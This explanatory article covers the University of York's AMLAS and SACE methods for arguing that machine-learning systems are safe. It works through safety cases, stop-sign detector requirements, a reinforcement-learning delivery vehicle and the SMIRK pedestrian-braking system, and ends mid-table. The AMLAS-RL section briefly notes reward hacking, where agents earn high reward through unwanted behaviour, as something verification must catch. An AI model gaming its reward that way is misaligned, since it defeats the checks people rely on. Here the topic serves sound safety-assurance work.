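# Applications of York's machine-learning assurance guidance in healthcare, driving and maritime projects

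## AMLAS, SACE and the projects that tried them

AMLAS and SACE are methods from the University of York, in England, for arguing that a system that includes machine learning is safe enough to use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a camera image. SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole car, ship or medical device that contains the component, and the place where it operates. York published AMLAS in February 2021 and SACE in July 2022. Both came out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university funded. The programme also supported 26 applied projects, known as demonstrators, between 2018 and 2023. Much of the evidence on how well the methods work in hospitals, on roads and at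 sea comes from those projects, along with some work by outsiders.

### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Engineers of conventional safety-related software write a detailed specification of what the program must do, build the program, and then check the code against the specification. Supervised learning, the kind of machine learning that AMLAS mainly addresses, has no such specification. Instead, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those answers. The training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where y = f(x) for some unknown function f, and the algorithm tries to find a function h that approximates f.

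Nobody can write f down. If x is one frame of high-definition video, it holds more than six million numbers, and no engineer can state which arrangements of them amount to a pedestrian. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe representative data sets as taking the place of the detailed specification. A gap in the data then becomes a gap in the specification, and data sets tend to lack rare events such as accidents. Neural networks are also harder to repair than ordinary software. When ordinary software fails a test, engineers can usually trace the failure to faulty code, but a neural network's failure seldom shows them what to change.

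In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need extra methods, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. AMLAS and SACE are two such methods, and both centre on the safety case, which comes from older industries.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear power, rail, defence and aviation have relied on safety cases for years. A safety case covers only the use and environment it states, so if it assumes that a clinician checks every result from a cancer-screening tool, it does not cover the same tool working alone.

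Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims (called "goals") to sub-claims, context, assumptions and evidence (called "solutions"). A very small argument might look like this.

```
GOAL       The pedestrian detector meets its safety
           requirements at road crossings.
             |---- CONTEXT: description of the crossings,
             |              weather and light levels covered
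             |
STRATEGY   Argue over each requirement on the model in turn.
             |
GOAL       The detector identifies people in the defined
           area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
             |
SOLUTION   Test results on images that the developers
           never saw.
```

Below the top claim, the strategy shows how that claim breaks into smaller ones, and the branch ends where evidence can support a claim directly. A real case would have one branch for every requirement and would mark its assumptions so that a reviewer could challenge them.

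York supplies ready-made argument patterns with blanks for the details of a particular system. They save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that a reused argument can be dangerous in the wrong setting. A tidy diagram also does not make weak evidence stronger. The patterns therefore use a black square to mark points where whoever writes the assurance case must add a further argument for trusting, say, the data or the list of hazards.

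### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development. Each stage takes an argument pattern as input and produces a completed part of the safety case. Teams may repeat the stages several times, since a bad test result can mean returning to the data or even the requirements.

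In Stage 1, scoping, the team starts with the system safety requirements, which are the conditions the whole system must meet to control its hazards, and with descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role. The team then decides which share of those requirements the component must meet. At this stage, the component's requirements do not mention machine learning. One example in the guidance requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from it. If a radar or a human supervisor could catch the detector's mistakes, its requirements may be less demanding, but the team must also allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

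In stage 2 the team translates that share into ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the model. They always cover performance and robustness, where robustness is the ability to handle inputs somewhat unlike the training examples. "Correct position" becomes a position within 5 pixels of the true one, and the detector must find people in any pose and across the expected range of lighting. The team then validates the requirements by expert review or simulation, and the stage produces both the requirements and the validation results. Translating safety needs into measurable requirements is hard because a generic accuracy score treats all errors alike, yet misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is far worse than misreading it as 30.

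Stage 3, data management, takes in the ML safety requirements. It produces data requirements with a justification for them, the data sets themselves, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them. The data requirements address four properties:

- Relevance is the match between the data and the intended setting. X-ray images for a British diagnostic tool should come from the types of machine that British hospitals use.
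- Completeness is coverage of the conditions that vary in operation. For 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are already 16,856 combinations to look for.
- Balance is the distribution of examples across classes and other features that matter. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%).
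- Accuracy is the faithfulness of the samples and their labels to the truth. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30% fewer errors once three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote.

The data also fall into three sets. Developers build the model with development data, which include what machine-learning engineers usually call training and validation data. They compare candidate models on internal test data. A separate team gathers verification data with the aim of breaking the model, and keeps them hidden from the developers until they consider a model fit for release. This is because developers who know about a specific failure can nearly always find a model that avoids it without fixing the wider weakness behind it.

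It is unclear how far the four properties apply to verification data. The 2021 guidance calls for all three sets to meet the data requirements. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still wanted verification data to be accurate and relevant, but no longer required it to be balanced or complete, because a good verification set deliberately over-represents hard cases. The later position seems more sensible, but it means that a model's average score on such a set is a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

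Model learning, stage 4, uses the ML safety requirements, the development data and the internal test data. It produces a chosen model, the model's internal test results and a log explaining the main decisions. Several candidates may pass every requirement, with one missing fewer pedestrians and another raising fewer false alarms. The log should record why the team chose the model it did.

Stage 5 is verification. It uses the model, the requirements and the hidden data to produce results and a verification log. Each requirement needs at least one verification activity, and the verifiers must be sufficiently independent of the developers. Besides testing, they can use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model has a stated property. These proofs cover only limited conditions. For example, a proof that a network's answer for one image holds as long as no pixel changes by more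 than 0.06 gives little evidence of how the network copes with rain.

The sixth stage, deployment, takes as inputs the model, the system safety requirements, the system and environment descriptions and a set of operational scenarios. In the 2021 text, it produces integration test results and a log of expected erroneous behaviour, so that the wider system can tolerate it. A car might accept a detection only if most frames in a short series agree. Paterson and colleagues reorganise the stage around a log of deployment assumptions, such as the hardware and software libraries in use, and give more space to monitoring after release. Projects that followed the 2021 text may therefore have less material on deployment than a reader of the newer one would expect.

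Two limits of AMLAS affect nearly every case. It focuses primarily on supervised learning that finishes before deployment, so reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, fits only loosely. It also takes the system safety requirements as given, and its scoping argument includes the explicit assumption that someone else has identified them correctly.

### SACE and the place of AMLAS within it

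SACE covers much of that earlier work. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), keeps the eight stages of the 2022 version and revises mainly the last stage. As with AMLAS, each stage produces its own part of the argument.

| SACE stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Concept of the system | Autonomous capabilities, operational domain model, operating scenarios |
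| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Domain model, operating scenarios | Analysis of the system's decisions, validated hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, a definition of "sufficiently safe" | System safety requirements, any reduced operating domain, justification |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above, design at this level | Requirements for this level, justification |
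| 5. Design | Requirements for this level, design process | Design, development log, justification, independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Design at this level, domain model | Safety analysis, design changes or new requirements |
| 7. Operation out of context | Domain model, features of the world outside it, model of transitions, accepted risks | Assessment of the boundary and transitions, minimum-risk strategy, proof that the system follows it |
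| 8. Verification | Operating context, safe operating concept, requirements for each level | Verification strategy, plan, log and results |

Carmakers call the conditions in which they intend a system to work, such as road type, weather and speed, its operational design domain. SACE's operational domain model extends the idea to any autonomous system. How much detail the model should include is a matter of judgement. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse a category because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, but each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse.

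Stage 2 then defines a hazard by combining an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on it to the right, and the car enters. In a medical example, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged. The machine's estimate of the situation at that moment may explain the failure, but SACE leaves it out of the hazard definition because the decision determines whether harm follows.

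Stage 7 has no real counterpart in AMLAS and is probably the part of SACE most relevant to shipping. The guidance gives the example of a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. As the channel narrows and widens, control passes between ship and crew, and either can end up in control at the wrong moment. Handing over to a person is not an easy remedy, because drivers in experiments cited by Hawkins and colleagues needed around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over from the automation.

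AMLAS enters SACE at stage 4, when engineers pass each safety requirement down through the levels of the design, for example from the car to its control system, then to perception, and then to the pedestrian detector. If the component at the lowest level uses machine learning, SACE suggests using AMLAS to assure it. The safety requirement allocated to the detector is then an input to AMLAS scoping. The top claim of the completed AMLAS case is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. This supports the matching component-level claim in the SACE case. SACE stage 8 then adds verification of the subsystems and of the whole car. The first four stages of SACE also supply the argument that the allocated requirements are right, which AMLAS assumes.

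Teams that use both AMLAS and SACE still need a definition of "sufficiently safe" from elsewhere, because SACE assumes one without providing it. Hawkins and colleagues mention a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe a self-driving car should be. It offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or something better than the average driver. None of them won a majority. SACE also does not cover managing safety once a system is in service, the stage at which several of the medical projects found their problems.

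### The demonstrator projects and the cases

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *AAIP Demonstrators* page lists 26 projects, 18 of them in healthcare, driving or maritime settings. The other eight were in manufacturing, mining, quarrying, space, farming and aviation.

- Health and social care (11): assisted-living robots (ALMI), machine learning in healthcare (SAFR), AI in ambulance response (ASSIST), human factors in AI, safety of the AI Clinician, assistive robots (UWE), medication management (SAM), social credibility, autonomous incidents, trustworthy assurance (TEA-DH) and human-centred explainability (HCE).
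- Road vehicles (4): shared control between driver and car (SafeSCAD), automatic rating of autonomous systems (ATM), explaining autonomous decisions (SAX) and adapting current engineering processes (TIGARS).
- Maritime (3): the boundaries of autonomy (BOAUT), safe unmanned marine systems (ALADDIN), and regulation and liability in autonomous shipping (Swansea University).

Not all 18 projects on this list were trials of AMLAS or SACE. The programme was nearly three years old when the first AMLAS guidance appeared, and many of the projects began before either method existed. Some informed the guidance, and others worked on related problems. The 2021 AMLAS text describes validation through case studies as work for the coming months, and the July 2026 version of SACE still describes case studies as planned.

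Authorship also matters when weighing the evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York centre that now publishes both methods, gives three papers as example uses on its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. York researchers helped write the papers on the AI Clinician, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, and on a satellite system for spotting wildfires. The third paper, on the SMIRK pedestrian-braking system, came from an independent Swedish team led by Markus Borg and is the best-documented driving case. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants may consider for aircraft with machine learning, which shows that the method has standing with a regulator but not that it improves safety.

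Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) have since published a variant of AMLAS for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Paterson and colleagues name three open questions for AMLAS itself: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify data requirements from a safety point of view, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

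The table gives the main cases. "None listed" means that neither Paterson and colleagues nor the Centre's page lists the project as a use of AMLAS. The project may still have used either method partially or informally. The dates 2018–2023 cover the whole programme.

| Case | Setting | Date | Kind of evidence | AMLAS or SACE applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign detector (Paterson and colleagues) | Road | 2025 | Worked example on paper | AMLAS in full, as an illustration |
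| Trained vehicle controller (Imrie and colleagues) | Vehicle control | 2025 | Worked example | Adapted version, AMLAS-RL |
| SMIRK pedestrian braking | Road | 2022–2023 | Simulation | AMLAS in full, for the learned component |
| TIGARS | Road | 2020 | Gap analysis | Neither; it predates both |
| SafeSCAD | Road | 2018–2023 | Driver experiments | None listed |
| AI Clinician | Hospital | 2022 | Past patient records | AMLAS in part |
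| Review by makers of medical AI | Healthcare | 2022 | Consultation with manufacturers | AMLAS appraised, not applied |
| Prostate-cancer diagnosis aid | Hospital | By 2025 | Observation in clinical use | AMLAS, at least stages 1 and 6 |
| BOAUT and ALADDIN | Maritime | 2018–2023 | Vessel trials and field data | None listed |
| Expert workshops | Maritime | 2024 | Expert judgement | None listed |

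## Worked examples on paper: a stop-sign detector and a trained vehicle controller

Paterson and colleagues explain AMLAS through a hypothetical camera-based detector that must recognise stop signs so that a self-driving car halts in time. The example is useful because it starts with a hazard and ends with a number that a machine-learning team could test against, and a reader can check whether each step follows from the one before.

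### From a missed sign to three requirements

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters the junction and hits something. Safety engineers start by deciding how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the engineers use the frame rate and the car's decision software to work out in how many frames the detector must find the sign. The distance at which detection must start depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a poor surface.

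Paterson and colleagues give no figures for these steps, only the three requirements at the end of them:

- The detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame, since braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.
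- The detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, since a sign beside a motorway exit may apply only to cars that are leaving.

### Forty frames per sign

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and the camera takes 10 frames a second. The car covers the last 80 metres in four seconds, during which the camera takes about 40 frames. A 95% detection rate allows two missed frames per sign, on average.

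Whether this is safe depends on how the misses are distributed. If they are independent, the chance of missing five given frames in a row is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. A run of five could start at any of 36 points in the approach, which raises the chance to roughly one in 90,000 signs, still a rare event. But if the detector finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, because a branch covers half of it, it is right in 760 of 800 frames. That is also exactly 95%, and the car drives through one junction in twenty without stopping.

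The car also can't use all 40 frames. Gentle braking from 20 metres per second, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 67 metres. That leaves 13 metres, or six to seven frames, to decide, so a run of five misses at the start of the approach is much worse than five scattered across it.

Clustering is the more realistic assumption, because neighbouring video frames show nearly the same picture. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated. Clustering also matters for crashes. In the car-following simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

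A requirement could therefore limit runs of misses directly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses and five more lead to a crash. *The missing link* (2021) gives a safety-case template with a separate step for this problem, which uses a formula to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probabilities of errors in single frames. The stop-sign example needs such a formula to connect "95% of frames" to "chance of missing a sign", but Paterson and colleagues leave it out.

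"Any stop sign" could also be read more strictly, to mean that the detector must find each sign in at least 95% of that sign's own frames, missing it in no more than two of 40. This reading would rule out the detector that never finds the twentieth sign. But testers would have to group their results by sign, which they can't do with a collection of unrelated photographs.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) does the missing calculation for a similar system, which warns pilots about no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety target allows a missed sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The software checks 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds one in at least six of them. Using the binomial distribution, Pai calculates that the system meets the target if the detector misses the sign in no more than about 12.4% of images, and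 sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

The binomial distribution assumes independent images, and Pai accepts that consecutive frames are not independent. Pai therefore lets engineers use the formula to set a requirement but not to verify that a detector meets it. If misses cluster completely, so that each sign is missed in every frame or in none, a detector that misses 10% of images misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Engineers therefore still have to test the detector on complete vehicle approaches to signs.

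The limit on false detections has the same weakness. At 10 frames a second, a 1% limit allows up to six false frames a minute. If the software waits for three detections in a row and false detections are independent, it raises a false alarm about once in 28 hours of driving. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in every frame would still cause a false alarm.

### Mean average precision

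In stage 2 of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues turn all three requirements into a single requirement that the model's "mean average precision" for stop signs be at least 0.90. This metric builds on simpler ones, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) define in *EPSM*.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well the detector's box around an object matches the true box. It is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover:

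IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A square box that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 0.5. Testers choose a cut-off, commonly 0.5 or 0.7, and count a detection as correct if it reaches the cut-off. They can then calculate two rates:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

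The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If engineers lower the confidence needed for a detection, the detector finds more signs (higher recall) but usually raises more false alarms (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the N classes of object:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

mAP = (AP₁ + … + AP_N) / N

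Because stop signs are the only class, averaging over classes has no effect. Some researchers also average over several IoU cut-offs. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, includes both a score at a cut-off of 0.5 and a stricter average over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. The stop-sign requirement doesn't specify a cut-off, so the required 0.90 might be fairly easy to reach or very hard.

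### Why 0.90 does not settle the three requirements

Paterson and colleagues choose mAP because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of location, which correspond roughly to their three requirements. But the combined score can stay high when any one of the requirements fails, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

A detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of frames, misses it in the rest and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of exactly 0.90. That is enough to pass, although the safety requirement was 95%.

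Precision is a problematic measure of false detections because it depends on how many test images contain signs. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the frames without one. On 1,000 test frames, half of them with signs, it makes 475 correct detections and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99%. On a road where only 10 frames in 1,000 contain a sign, the same detector averages 9.5 correct detections and 9.9 false ones, so its precision falls to about 49%. Testers therefore can't tell from precision whether the detector meets a per-frame limit on false detections unless they also know how common signs are.

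The position requirement is in metres, but IoU compares boxes in an image. Sideways errors are a minor concern, because at an IoU cut-off of 0.5, a box around a sign 75 centimetres wide can be off by only about 25 centimetres, well inside the 1.2-metre limit. Errors in distance can be much larger. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a box 10% too small in width and height would place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres, yet still have an IoU of 0.81. Another sensor might correct this error, but it would not show up in the IoU score.

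Average precision also summarizes performance across every confidence setting, but the car uses only one. Two detectors with the same score can miss very different numbers of signs at the setting the engineers choose.

Paterson and colleagues would not dispute most of this. They write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and the 2021 guidance already warned against relying on one measure. They also require a separate justification for the 0.90 threshold, showing that the detector satisfies all three original requirements. For position, they propose calculating real distances from the development images and showing that an IoU poor enough to break the mAP limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this check tests the converse of what a safety argument needs to show, which is that every position error above 1.2 metres leads to a failed score. The check could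 succeed even if many such errors passed.

Later in the example, developers compare candidate models on missed and false detections, and engineers check all three requirements again after they compress the model to fit the car's computer. A real project could avoid much of the difficulty by testing the three requirements directly and keeping mAP as a score for developers.

Other researchers have moved away from mAP for similar reasons. Gamerdinger and colleagues weight each missed object by the likelihood and severity of a collision, because a detector with high standard scores can still make errors that lead to severe accidents. *LFA* (2026), a method for spotting a detector's failures while it runs, counts a frame as an error if the detector misses even one object, because a frame's mAP can hide a single miss.

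AMLAS offers limited help with the choice. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, find that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to define or assess ML safety requirements. Hawkins is a lead author of both methods, so York is openly acknowledging a gap in its own guidance, probably the most important one that the stop-sign example exposes.

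### Rain, fog and borrowed images

A second requirement for the model is robustness. The detector must keep its mAP of 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare settings, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obstruction (up to half the sign) and three degrees of damage. These conditions make 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements include images of every viable one.

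It is unclear whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each condition or only overall. If 5% of the test images show dense fog, a detector that finds no signs in those images but is perfect on the rest would score about 0.95, so it would pass overall despite failing in fog.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show why each condition needs its own test. They worked with car detectors that use lidar, a laser-based sensor, and chose a cut-off that kept wrong detections within a limit in one condition. When they treated each frame as independent, the same cut-off broke limits set in advance once they moved from near to far distances or from clear weather to rain. But frames from one drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead, neither of their public data sets, KITTI and nuScenes, was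 large enough to show that a detector met any of the limits.

The data stage of the stop-sign example involves some realistic compromises. The images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those showing signs not used in Britain. It also merges rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data, and adds synthetic images because few real ones show heavy rain. The data still differ from British roads in that German signs mostly stand on the right and British ones on the left, which a requirement about types of sign would not reveal.

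Paterson and colleagues draw a curve on which mAP falls below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. If ordinary fog stays below 0.5, the team can argue that the detector is robust enough. The example fairly illustrates how a list of weather conditions leads to a test and then to a claim in the safety case. It can't show that real evidence would be good enough, because the curve doesn't come from measurements. A real team would have to say what 0.5 means in metres of visibility and show that its artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does.

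### AMLAS-RL and the simulated delivery vehicle

The stop-sign detector learns from labelled images, but a reinforcement-learning program, called an agent, learns by trial and reward, as the AI Clinician does. An agent has no fixed set of labelled examples for a safety engineer to inspect, so Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS into AMLAS-RL.

Imrie and colleagues' example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that uses 48 distance readings to set the speed of each wheel. The goal, unsafe zones and an obstacle appear in random places on each mission. They require the vehicle to reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps per mission in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

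Developers don't have to translate these requirements into a metric like mAP. The agent has full control of the vehicle, so the system's requirements and the model's are the same. An agent that controlled only the steering would need separate requirements. Developers also flag any requirement that conflicts with the goal, such as staying out of an unsafe zone that lies on the shortest route, because they must deal with the conflict when they design the rewards.

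The largest change is in data management. A training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets, and the developers don't see the verification plan. The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator and how the team uses it. Accuracy means the simulator reproduces real physics, and relevance means its sensor readings resemble the real vehicle's. Completeness means covering the operating environment. Balance requires a training plan that leads the agent to explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

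Verification changes less, but it has to cover more than the reward, because agents sometimes earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In the example, the verification team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 runs to build a Markov model, a simplified description of the vehicle's possible situations and the chances of moving between them, and analysed the model with model-checking software.

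| Test | Reached goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit of 20 per mission) | Hit obstacle (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Markov model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass the random tests but missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data management stage to reconsider the plans. The finding counts in the method's favour because the developers' own tests had not revealed the problem.

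The passes are only weak evidence that the target was met. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. The team would need roughly 10,000 missions at the same success rate to be reasonably confident of meeting the target. The failure at 57.6% is no more certain, because it is based on only 250 missions.

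As in the stop-sign example, the limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages over all missions. An average of 23.48 steps means that some missions exceeded the limit. Some could still have exceeded it when the average was 15.51. For example, if a quarter of missions spent 62 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of the missions had exceeded the limit threefold.

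The printed formulas for the Markov model also contain an error. They use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but swap the two numbers in the safety properties, which as written require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The text makes the intended meaning clear, and the error may exist only in the printed version. Still, it shows why AMLAS requires a justification that formal properties match the requirement they represent.

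Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so they don't test whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a physical machine, which is the hardest question for a real project. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They only describe the deployment stage, because the vehicle never passed verification.

### The York authors' open questions

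Paterson and colleagues accept that their paper is mainly about concepts and method. They are now using research case studies to examine whether AMLAS is practical, whether it produces a clear safety case, and how that case fits into the safety case for the whole system. York's own full application of AMLAS is to a satellite-based wildfire alert system, where the safety argument addresses two hazards, missing an emergency and falsely reporting one.

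The stop-sign example illustrates their three open questions, on metrics, data requirements and keeping evidence valid. The 0.90 threshold still lacks a derivation. The example also includes a requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, with no explanation of why that would make a car safer at stop signs. Keeping the detector's evidence valid would mean noticing missed signs on roads where nobody is labelling the images.

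Paterson and colleagues also want to try AMLAS on larger, real-world deployments, develop practical tools for engineers, and extend the method to other kinds of machine learning. Imrie and colleagues have yet to work out how far the model learning stage overlaps with the preceding data stage in reinforcement learning. Developers design the reward during model learning, but the reward influences which situations the agent explores, and therefore the data that the earlier stage was supposed to settle.

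## Pedestrian braking in simulation: requirements and data

SMIRK is an emergency braking system, existing only in a simulator, that applies a car's brakes when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The Swedish research institute RISE and four companies (Semcon, Infotiv, QRTECH and Combitech) built it during a two-year project. They released it as open-source software with a complete safety case for its learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) say they believe this work is the first full application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

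AMLAS's developers at York gave the SMIRK team a workshop, and many of the system's requirements originated at York. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had already worked out requirements for a similar detector in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, and the SMIRK team adapted most of them. Four of those six researchers also wrote the AMLAS guidance. SMIRK is therefore good evidence that outsiders can follow the method, but weaker evidence that they can derive safety requirements with it.

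### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a human driver, who still does the driving. A radar finds objects ahead, and a camera helps to establish whether they are people:

1. Software uses the radar readings to calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The calculation assumes that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction.
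2. If the time to collision is under 4 seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. The team trained it from scratch to find only pedestrians.
3. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a second network, called an autoencoder, checks whether the image looks like the training data.
4. Hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible. One rule is that pedestrians don't fly.
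5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

An autoencoder compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unusual object. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the image into 1,024 numbers, and the software rejects the object if the mean squared difference exceeds 0.004. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but small objects took up so little of a rural scene that they hardly changed the difference. The autoencoder now receives only the area around the detected object, stretched to the proportions of an average pedestrian.

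This check is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which the team calls a safety cage. It is meant to prevent needless braking, but it can also make SMIRK miss pedestrians. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, whatever later images contain. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, SMIRK does not apply emergency braking for that person. A single miss by YOLOv5 is less serious because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved at most two metres.

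### Joining ISO 21448 to AMLAS

ISO 26262, the existing safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a pedestrian detector can work as designed and still miss someone in a dark coat. ISO 21448, Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise because the intended design isn't good enough. It was still a draft when the project ran, so the team followed an earlier specification from 2019.

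Under SOTIF, engineers specify what the system should do and analyse the risks. For each unacceptable risk, they look for the conditions that could trigger it. If the system would respond badly to those conditions, they change the design and repeat the analysis. They then verify the system by testing it in known hazardous scenarios, and validate it by searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely a car is to meet one. SOTIF doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

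The SMIRK team began with a prototype, then used SOTIF to write its first system requirements. It held a hazard workshop with people from every partner organisation. The resulting requirements became the system safety requirements that AMLAS takes as given, and from then on the team repeated SOTIF and AMLAS together. The team still assumes in its safety case that these requirements are right, but supports the assumption with the workshop results.

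Borg and colleagues found the two processes compatible. SOTIF kept the team focused on the whole system, including the sensors and brakes, while AMLAS set out what evidence the learned component needed. The team could also adopt both processes after building a prototype, which its industrial partners considered important.

RISE's *SMIRK*, the documentation for the code, also assumes that the surrounding development process fully meets ISO 26262 and that the developer can assure any external tools. Both are large assumptions for a real manufacturer, since YOLOv5 and the software behind the autoencoder are third-party products.

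### One pedestrian on a clear day

The team chose near-ideal conditions so it could finish a complete safety case. SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, through open green fields. It is daytime, the weather is clear, the sun is overhead and the sensors are clean. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic.

At most one pedestrian is present. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. These limits exclude two people walking together, someone lying on the road, and someone who steps out, sees the car and hesitates.

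The domain description also conflicts with the team's data specification. The description allows no objects other than the pedestrian, but the specification allows boxes, cones and other simple shapes. This matters because braking for such objects is one of SMIRK's two main hazards.

### From two hazards to six limits

The workshop identified those hazards as a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which is emergency braking when no collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

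SMIRK's single system safety requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into two ML safety requirements. For the "if" part, the learned component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds. For the "only if" part, it must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. This second requirement doesn't cover every false detection that could cause unnecessary braking, because a life-size advertisement showing a person might closely resemble the training data.

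The team then set six performance limits, which apply once the time to collision is below 4 seconds.

| What the team limits | Limit | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 m | 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | Inspired by some team members' earlier research |
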